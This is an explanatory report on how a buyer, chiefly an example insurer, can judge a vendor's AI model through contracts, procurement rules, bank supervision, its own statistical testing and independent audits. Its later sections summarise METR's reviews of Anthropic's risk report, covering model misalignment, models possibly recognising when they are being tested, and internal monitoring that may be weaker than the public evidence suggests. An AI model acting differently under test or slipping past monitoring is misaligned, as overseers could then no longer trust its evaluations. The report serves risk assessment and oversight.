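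The duties start at different times. Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and labs have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission's power to fine labs began on August 2, 2026. The Act originally set the same date for the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and insurance pricing. A company should check the start date for the high-risk duties in the current consolidated text of the Act, because much of the older guidance still gives August 2026.

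It is less certain how well this information reaches the companies that need it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through the Act's requirements with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They considered a hiring system that used another company's model, without fine-tuning, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that built the system was responsible for compliance, but the model's developer held some of the evidence the builder needed. Punzi and colleagues warn that if the developer doesn't supply it, the builder cannot complete its own evidence, the employer struggles to oversee the system, and the applicant bears the consequences. They studied one scenario with one bank and left measurement to later work, so the paper shows where gaps can arise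 but not how often labs refuse to fill them.

Public buyers in the EU can also start from the EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement, last updated in March 2025. These come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter version for others. In the full version, the supplier promises to manage risks, supply documentation and instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The clauses are voluntary, and a private insurer could adapt them. But they leave liability to the main contract, so the buyer still has to negotiate what the supplier owes if it breaks a promise.

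### What US federal agencies ask for

The US government has made requesting documentation a condition of purchase. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-26-04, applies to almost every language model that federal agencies buy. An agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources that help users work with the model properly; and a way for users to report bad outputs.

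The memorandum has the narrow purpose of implementing an executive order against "woke AI", and agencies use the documents to judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. For a more demanding use, an agency can also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests and any changes a reseller made to the developer's model. Vought advises agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a failure. He concedes that an agency buying through a reseller will learn only as much as the developer is willing to share. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

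The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains a clause that puts these requests into practice. The contractor must document known limitations and failure modes, including subjects on which the system is less reliable. It must give advance written notice of material changes likely to affect safety or accuracy. If it supplies a modified version of another company's model, it must explain on request what it changed and how the change should affect behaviour. It must also include the clause in its subcontracts at every level. If the contractor fails to correct a breach, the government can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or terminate the contract.

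This comes close to the binding vendor statements that the view calls for, though the warranty is weaker than it first appears. The contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual outputs, not that the outputs will be correct. The Department of Energy has far stronger rights to documentation than the insurer does, but it does not rely on documentation alone. It also requires tests of accuracy, bias, security and robustness before a system goes into operation.

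### What two labs promise their customers

The insurer has no federal clause, so it starts from the lab's standard terms. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic promises that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so will not break its own corporate rules. It supplies the service "as is", with no warranty about how the model will perform or that its answers will be accurate or complete.

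OpenAI went further in its May 2025 Services Agreement, warranting that its services would conform "in all material respects" to its documentation. ConductAtlas, an automated archive of companies' terms, lists a newer version dated January 1, 2026, so a buyer should check that the warranty is still there. The table compares the May 2025 agreement with Anthropic's terms.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
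|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | The service conforms in all material respects to its documentation |
| Accuracy of answers | No warranty; the customer must judge whether answers suit its use | No warranty; the customer must judge whether answers suit its use |
| Outside claims the lab will cover | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Outside claims the customer must cover | Claims over its data, or over use that breaks the usage policy | Claims over its application, its content, or use that breaks the agreement |
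| Usual limit on what the lab owes | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

Suppose an insurer pays Anthropic $150,000 a year, and the assistant's wrong answers about cover cost the insurer $400,000. Under the standard terms, the insurer could recover at most $150,000, and only after identifying a promise that Anthropic had broken. The intellectual property protection would not help, because the policyholders' complaint would be about bad advice.

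Under Anthropic's terms, a system card does not supply the missing promise. A clause near the end limits the parties' agreement to the terms themselves and the documents they incorporate, including the usage policy, the data processing addendum and the pricing page. The terms do not mention system cards. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the 99.53% in the September card describes the model but does not create a commitment to the customer.

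It is less clear whether the warranty in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement covers a system card. The agreement defined documentation as whatever OpenAI gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available", so a customer's lawyer could argue that it includes the card, which is public. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that documentation means technical instructions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) give that reading some support, because they tell customers to use the API according to the documentation on OpenAI's developer site. Even if the warranty did cover the card, most statements in a card report past tests. A report that the model performed well with OpenAI's prompt remains true if the model performs badly with the insurer's. Other areas of law, such as misrepresentation and consumer protection, may still apply to a false public statement.

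Unlike the published test results, which do not bind the labs, usage policies bind the buyer because both labs write them into the contract. If the insurer lets the assistant decide claims without the human review that Anthropic requires, the insurer breaks the agreement and may have to defend Anthropic against resulting lawsuits.

The standard terms also place duties on the buyer. Anthropic requires customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements in the model's answers without checking them, which is awkward for an assistant meant to explain insurance policies. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agent features do and for supervising them in a way that suits the possible consequences. It also withdraws its cover for infringing outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

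Two of the special conditions in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* could surprise the insurer. For trial services, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. For models it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may also keep inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it has promised a customer that it will not retain data. If the insurer sends medical details, it should find out before launch whether its model is a Covered Model.

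### Whether a buyer can get better terms

Large customers, at least, can negotiate a lab's standard terms. Anthropic allows amendments that both sides sign. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a signed order form took priority over the general terms. The insurer could ask that the contract include the test results it relied on, with the model version and test conditions, and require the lab to notify it of any correction. A lab may accept this more readily than a promise about the finished assistant, because the lab does not control the insurer's system prompt or data.

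One objection is that most buyers have too little leverage to get even this. The experience of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, suggests how hard it can be. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026 would have overridden sellers' commercial terms on AI. Industry objected, and the firm's later alert, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), describes a June revision that exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and gave sellers notice and time to fix a breach before termination.

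Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections in August to the US General Services Administration's AI contract clause. The clause took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). If the US government had to compromise on its terms, a much smaller buyer, such as a regional insurer, should not expect to dictate its own.

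Defenders of reliance can answer that small buyers benefit when large ones negotiate first. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies borrow the structure of the GSA clause without assuming that they have the GSA's bargaining power. The clause gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the new model and the right to test it. Notice that its model will soon be withdrawn is of little use to the insurer unless it can try the replacement first. The most valuable term in such a contract may therefore be the one that lets the buyer run its own tests instead of relying on the vendor's evidence.

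### What buyers do in practice

There is little public evidence on how companies use system cards. The accounts from the bankers' roundtable are anonymous, and the most useful figures come from state governments rather than companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

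These figures are shares of provisions, so a long contract could contain one strong transparency clause and still score poorly. They also leave out what officials read or asked before signing. Still, they give little reason to think that buyers routinely turn vendors' safety statements into enforceable promises. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, while Anthropic released three versions of Fable within six months, so a contract that covers only the original model could be out of date long before it expires.

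According to the same analysis, states often adopt a contract that another state has already negotiated, which saves time and staff but locks many governments into the same terms, including any weak ones. A common app for banks could have a similar fault. If it left out a question about Spanish, thousands of buyers might assume that somebody had checked.

Much of the other commentary comes from companies with something to sell. Compliance Week's *The two sides of the coin in AI risk management* (2026) covers a summit where panellists warned that AI's randomness and bias can undermine checks on suppliers, and said that examining a vendor's AI governance is increasingly essential. Klokner (2026), in *The State of AI Governance in Third-Party Risk*, introduces a session on vendors whose unmanaged use of AI led to fabricated citations and exposed personal data. The summit's host sells AI governance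 assessments and professional certificates. The failures may be real, but a few cases chosen for a conference do not show how common such failures are or whether a questionnaire would have prevented them.

### Gaps in the documents and duties that stay with the buyer

A vendor's documents may describe a different use from the buyer's, and a better contract would not fix that. Supporters of relying on the vendor usually reply that the buyer can limit its use to what the documents cover. For example, Anthropic's September tests included English but not Spanish, so the insurer could launch in English and wait for evidence on Spanish. It could also limit the assistant to general questions, which need little testing beyond what the lab has already done. These limits take little effort and are often sensible, although Spanish-speaking customers would have to wait.

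The reply works less well for the insurer's own system prompt and policy wordings. No lab has tested the model with these, so more disclosure by the lab would not help. A contact-centre vendor may know more, since it wrote some of the instructions, but it will have tested with sample policies or other customers' documents.

A company also can't easily shift legal responsibility to its AI vendor. Anthropic leaves the customer to judge whether outputs suit its use and when a person should review them. Under US banking guidance, a bank similarly remains responsible for an activity it hands to someone else, a position the Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors accept.

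A defender of reliance can accept that a company is responsible for a result without having to repeat every test behind it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a "deployer" to follow instructions, supervise and monitor. A company that chose a well-documented model, kept within its stated uses and watched the results could reasonably defend its decision, and that should be enough for the meeting assistant.

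The insurer would find it harder to give such an account of its coverage answers. Nobody has measured how often the model misreads this insurer's exclusions, so the documents contain no error rate to weigh against the harm. If the assistant wrongly tells a family that their policy covers flood damage, the family will complain to the insurer, and the insurer's contract with the lab will do little to help it recover the loss.

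## The case for testing the system the company will run

The insurer can measure how often its assistant misreads its exclusions itself, because it has the policy wordings, years of customers' questions and a claims department that knows the right answers. People who favour this kind of testing think buyers can measure most of the risks they care about in the same way, because risk depends on how a model is used rather than on the model itself.

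The insurer's meeting assistant and its coverage assistant may run on the same model, but a mistake by the coverage assistant can do far more harm. The risk also depends on the users, since a policyholder probably won't notice a misquoted deductible that a claims handler probably would. Only the insurer knows its users, its data and the permissions it will grant, so the lab cannot tell it whether either product is safe, even if every number in the system card is correct.

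### What US supervisors ask of a bank that buys a model

US bank supervision is the most developed example of this approach. Banks have long used statistical models to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate losses, and they buy many of these models from vendors. From 2011 the main supervisory text was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on models and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

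The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) states that "a similar model at two different banking organizations may present different risks". It traces inherent risk to factors such as a model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its inputs. A model's materiality is determined by exposure, which is how much the bank's decisions depend on the output, and purpose, which is what the bank uses the model for. More material models need more thorough checks. A lab knows a great deal about its model's complexity and assumptions, but exposure and purpose depend on the bank. The guidance warns that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

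The main check is validation, which establishes whether a model works for its intended use and where it fails. Validation generally comes before first use, but if an urgent need forces a bank to start sooner, the agencies suggest that it limit the model's use or watch it more closely. Validation includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. The insurer could do this by comparing the assistant's answers about coverage with the decisions its claims staff later made. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force a change, a combination the agencies call "effective challenge".

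The agencies apply the same principles to vendors' products, although they accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. Employees or an outside firm can validate the product. The bank should understand the product's design, development data and performance, and keep checking that it remains accurate and fit for purpose. If the bank customises the product, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes as part of validation. By that standard, the insurer's system prompt, filters and database connection are all customisations, which the insurer would have to evaluate even if it accepted every figure in the system card.

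The insurer can apply that standard only by analogy. In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI from the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. For anything the guidance does not cover, they say only that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

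The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the AI exclusion, the asset threshold, the disclaimer and streamlined expectations for validating vendors' models among the main changes from the 2011 text. The leading official case for testing therefore became less demanding in 2026, just as banks were buying many more AI products. It also contains no data on whether banks that validate vendor models have fewer failures, so it relies on supervisors' experience.

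American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* welcomes the exclusion, because SR 11-7 suited statistical models that always give the same output for the same input. But it warns against removing a framework without replacing it. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office had found SR 11-7 was legally a rule, though it was labeled guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks about AI despite the exclusion.

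### How supervisors filled the gap

In September 2026 the umbrella group of the state banking agencies published a playbook for inspecting AI. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the playbook sets out the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that the state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of these banks are far below the $30 billion threshold, so the playbook reaches companies closer in size to a regional insurer. By November, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026), state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling banks how they expected them to document their use of it. Harker, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), argued that examiners already had some tools to make sure these systems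 operate safely.

On November 4 the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, so the term includes an ordinary customer service assistant and does not imply superhuman ability.

The OCC divides the framework into sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, how much the system can do alone and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps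 staff with drafts.

The OCC places Section 2.9, on vendors, under assurance, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit, as one source of evidence that controls keep working. In this arrangement, checks on the vendor complement the bank's own tests rather than replace them.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes what the components could involve. Before launch and after a material change, a bank may write down what the system is and isn't for, who may use it, which data it can read, which actions it can take and when a person must review them. The bank may monitor average performance and also rare events that could do serious harm. It may also adapt its validation to models that a vendor updates continuously and whose answers vary between runs. Because answers vary, the insurer should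 ask each of its most important test questions several times.

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC set no expectations for banks in the framework and does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably study it anyway, since their examiners may use it.

In September, the OCC, the two other agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed separate guidance on suppliers in general, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-46. The public can comment until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) lists four components: identifying and assessing risks, overseeing them in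 proportion to their significance, making informed decisions about which remaining risks to accept, and governance. Examiners would take account of a bank's reasonable judgement about risk, and the guidance would again be non-binding.

This proposal gives weaker support to testing a customer service assistant than the OCC's framework does. The 2023 guidance it would replace called for closer oversight of activities with a significant impact on customers. Under the proposal, a relationship is "higher-risk" if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. A bank could reasonably conclude that an assistant that misleads 30 families a year meets neither condition. The factors for classifying a use in the OCC's framework include its impact on customers and whether the bank can reverse the decision.

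The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, took a similar position for all industries in its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. This voluntary guide has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company maps the setting, the users and the possible harms, then measures the system under conditions similar to those it will run in. The framework suits the insurer better than the bank documents do in one respect, because no bank supervisor oversees the insurer. But NIST does not set a pass mark, so the insurer has to decide how many failures it can tolerate and how many tests it needs to show that the system stays below that number.

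### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Suppose the insurer's assistant holds 40,000 conversations a month, and 0.5% of them, or 200, contain a harmful request. These and the other traffic figures below are illustrative. The assistant would give about 11 harmful answers a month at Fable 5.1's failure rate of 5.33% without a system prompt, and about one at the claude.ai rate of 0.47%.

The number of harmful answers depends on how the product is used as much as on its system prompt. Suppose the meeting assistant also holds 40,000 conversations a month, but 0.01% of them contain a harmful request. It receives four such requests a month, and even at the higher rate it gives a harmful answer about once every five months.

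These calculations assume that the insurer's harmful requests resemble the lab's, which they probably don't. A benchmark score is an average over different kinds of request, weighted by how many of each kind the lab included. Imagine a model that gives harmful help with 20% of requests to inflate an insurance claim and with 1% of all other harmful requests. If claim fraud makes up 2% of a benchmark, the overall failure rate is:

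0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.4%

If claim fraud makes up 60% of the insurer's harmful requests, the rate is:

0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 1% = 12.4%

The model is the same in both cases, but the insurer would see about 25 failures a month instead of the three it expected from the benchmark. The mix of questions can also work in the insurer's favour, since few people ask an insurer about the illegal substances that lowered Fable 5.1's score.

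Harmless questions may cause more trouble than harmful ones. If one conversation in ten is about whether the policy covers something, the assistant gives 4,000 such answers a month. An error rate of 1% would mean 40 wrong answers, nearly four times the number of harmful answers at the 5.33% rate. The insurer's claims staff could estimate the error rate by marking a sample. If they found three errors in 300 answers, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. That means 8 to 116 wrong answers a month, so the insurer may want a larger sample before it decides that the assistant is good enough.

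### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the insurer sends its assistant a number of harmful requests, *n*, and the assistant handles every one properly. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the insurer sets that chance at 5%:

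(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To support a rate below 0.47%, it needs 3 ÷ 0.0047, or about 640 clean tests.

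| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful answers a month at that bound, from 200 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 640 | 0.47% | About 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2, or one every five months |

A project team might find 50 clean tests convincing, but they cannot rule out even a failure rate of 5.33%.

A clean run of 640 tests is also hard to achieve. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, far better than the target, would pass all 640 only about half the time. One failure therefore doesn't make the product unfit, but it raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the insurer would need about 1,000 tests to support the same claim. The insurer should choose the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps adding tests until the result looks good will end up with a bound that is too low.

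The tests must also be independent. If a tester writes 20 requests and rewords each one 32 times, the insurer may learn little more from the 640 tests than it would from 20. If the insurer changes the system prompt to fix a failure, it needs new requests, because the new prompt may fix only the cases the team has already seen. The insurer also needs more tests if the grader misses failures. If the grader misses one in five, the insurer needs about 800 tests with no reported failures instead of 640.

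The bound applies only to the kind of request tested. To get the same assurance in both English and Spanish, the insurer needs about 640 clean tests in each.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the configuration that was tested. SR 26-2 recommends considering further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC framework includes a new risk assessment after material changes. For the insurer, six kinds of change should trigger a new test.

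| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The insurer moves from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | The full set, including coverage questions |
| System prompt | The marketing team adds a line about fast settlements | Harmful requests, wrong refusals and questions on the new subject |
| Tools | The assistant can now change a customer's address | Each new action, including attempts to trigger it through hidden text |
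| Data | The insurer rewrites its flood exclusion | Coverage questions on the affected policies |
| User group | The insurer opens the assistant to Spanish speakers | Harmful requests and coverage questions in Spanish |
| System card | The lab corrects a figure or reports a new weakness | The claims the insurer relied on, and the new weakness |

A new tool calls for a new test even if the model stays the same. Researchers have examined this by running the same models in different scaffolds. Small edits to the system prompt are easier to overlook, because someone in marketing can make one in a minute without asking the risk team. The insurer could require a short automatic test before any new prompt goes live.

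The insurer will not always know that something has changed, because the lab can alter its live safeguards and a software vendor can rewrite its own instructions. The insurer can watch for such changes with a small weekly test. For example, it could send 100 harmful requests, chosen at random from a large pool, and investigate whenever the system fails on three or more. If the true failure rate stays at 0.47%, the insurer will get a false alarm about once every 80 weeks. If the rate jumps to 5.33%, the test will detect it in the first week about nine times out of ten. The test would often miss a smaller rise, such as one to 1%, so it cannot replace the full set of tests after a known change.

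### What testing costs and what it misses

Critics of this view first object to the time testing takes. If an employee needs two minutes to read and mark each answer, 640 answers take about 21 hours, and adding Spanish makes it 43. Coverage questions add more time, and the insurer has to repeat much of the work for every new version of the model. The insurer handles 40,000 conversations a month, so it can justify spending a week or two on each version. Supporters of testing can accept that this would be a waste for the meeting assistant. A model can do most of the marking if employees check a sample of its decisions, and the insurer can reuse many of its coverage questions.

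Finding people with the skill to test the system is harder than finding the time. Claims staff can tell whether an answer about a burst pipe is right, but few of them could write a long conversation in which a customer gradually talks the model out of its limits. The insurer can hire someone with that skill, and the agencies accept validation by outside parties in SR 26-2. The proposed third-party guidance would also let banks manage supplier risk through a consortium or consider the work of consultants and auditors. Several regional insurers could likewise share a collection of difficult conversations, and each could add questions about its own policies.

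Hiring someone skilled to run the tests does not make the result independent, however. In a small company, that person may report to the manager who promised the launch date. They may know exactly how the assistant fails and still lack the standing that "effective challenge" requires.

Buyers also lack access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and to its training data. SR 26-2 asks a bank to understand a vendor model's design and development data, but labs keep much of this information secret. Small buyers can do little about this secrecy. The OCC has noted that consolidation among essential suppliers, including AI suppliers, can weaken community banks' negotiating power. The trade associations complain that large vendors can refuse to share test results.

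Supporters reply that the insurer does not need the weights to find out how often the assistant misstates a deductible, because it can see the answers. The agencies make a similar allowance in SR 26-2, noting that comparing a model with others may be more practical than studying its theory. The supporters' reply works well for common errors but less well for failures that occur only under unusual conditions, because a tester who knows nothing about the training has little idea which conditions to try.

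Rare harms are the most serious difficulty. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice to a distressed customer in one conversation in 100,000. By the rule of three, the insurer would need 300,000 tests without a failure to show that the true rate is below this. At 40,000 customer conversations a month, the failure would occur about once every two and a half months, so a customer would almost certainly encounter it before a tester did. A lab with a thousand customers of this size would have about 400 such conversations a month to learn from, provided it could see and recognise them.

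Supporters of testing can answer that random sampling is the wrong method for rare harms. The insurer can instead search for them deliberately by concentrating on conversations with bereaved or desperate customers. It can also add protections that work whatever the model does, such as passing a conversation to an employee as soon as a customer mentions suicide, and test that handover with hundreds of phrasings. These steps may prevent much of the harm, but they do not measure how often the model itself would fail. To estimate that rate, the insurer needs someone who can observe far more conversations, usually the lab.

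## The case for independent audits, certificates and insurance

The lab can observe far more conversations than any of its customers, but it has a product to sell. It chooses the tests, scores the answers and decides which results to publish. Customers cannot look inside the model, and much of the evidence that would settle their doubts is confidential. People who favour independent checks therefore want someone with no stake in the sale to examine that evidence.

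In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that labs have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. Longer system cards would therefore not be enough. Financial auditors see a company's private records and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to do the same for the most capable AI models, using non-public information to verify labs' safety and security claims.

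One thorough audit could serve every company that buys the model, as with the banks' proposed common app. The difficulty is finding a check that covers something the insurer needs to know.

### What an outside tester does before release

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit without writing harder tasks. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

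When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR also ran a few tests during 10 business days of API access. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it for the system card. A buyer who reads about external testing in a system card should therefore check how much of the evidence the tester gathered itself.

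Outside tests can improve a product. SecureBio's work, for example, led OpenAI to supply a better-protected variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. But METR was assessing how well a model could do AI research, which hardly matters to the insurer. The most relevant detail for the insurer is a minor one from June, when METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. Those tasks were nothing like customer service, but a company about to write two pages of instructions might take this finding as a reason to test them.

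### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from some kinds of misalignment. One limitation it notes is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

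In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

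METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. An office manager might consider a new clerk low-risk because the clerk is honest or because the clerk has no key to the safe, but the second reason no longer applies once the clerk is given a key. Similarly, an assessment that a model is low-risk because its capabilities are limited becomes weaker with each more capable model.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little chance of catching an error that was consistent with the rest of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor edits during Anthropic's review of the text but changed none of its conclusions.

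The insurer can reasonably infer that informed outsiders who were willing to criticise Anthropic in public saw no high risk of catastrophe from its models in July. It can also infer that a lab's public evidence may look stronger than the full evidence, so the insurer has reason to be cautious about other claims it cannot check. It should not apply the verdict to Fable 5.2, which came out almost four months after the report's July 15 cutoff.

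The review also does not show whether a customer service assistant is safe. Anthropic's argument is mostly about its internal use of its models, where it thinks misalignment is more likely to cause catastrophic harm than when customers use them. The monitoring it describes in detail is also internal. METR's doubts about monitoring therefore do not show that Anthropic would miss misuse of the insurer's assistant, but they give the insurer little reason to rely on Anthropic to notice problems.

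METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that models would automate research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic based part of its case on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. A buyer who read only "METR agrees that risk is very low" would have missed the problems with the survey and METR's reliance on evidence from outside the report.

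Anthropic has since given METR much more access. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), six METR staff began using Anthropic's internal tools and systems in October, with almost as much freedom as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and workspace, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

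More access has not made all the evidence public. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR disclosed in an accompanying paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's reading of it.

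### What a full audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the lab tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. AAL-1 matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading labs, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the lab's statements and examine the company more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the lab.

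The paper recommends auditing the whole company because a test of one component can mislead. A model might pass every test while the team that handles alerts has nobody on duty at weekends. Auditors would therefore examine models, interview staff and read governance records.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, makes a narrower kind of audit compulsory. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Akerman, another law firm, says transparency rules without verification leave the public with "buyer beware".

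The auditor checks whether the lab follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group. The lab must give the auditor all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026), and the auditor must follow the lab's security and confidentiality rules. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Customers cannot sue under the Act.

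These audits cover catastrophic risk, and the auditor judges the lab against a framework that the lab writes. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records a dispute over an earlier revision. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. An auditor who checks compliance has to apply the revised rules, whether or not the change was justified. Illinois does at least require a lab to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

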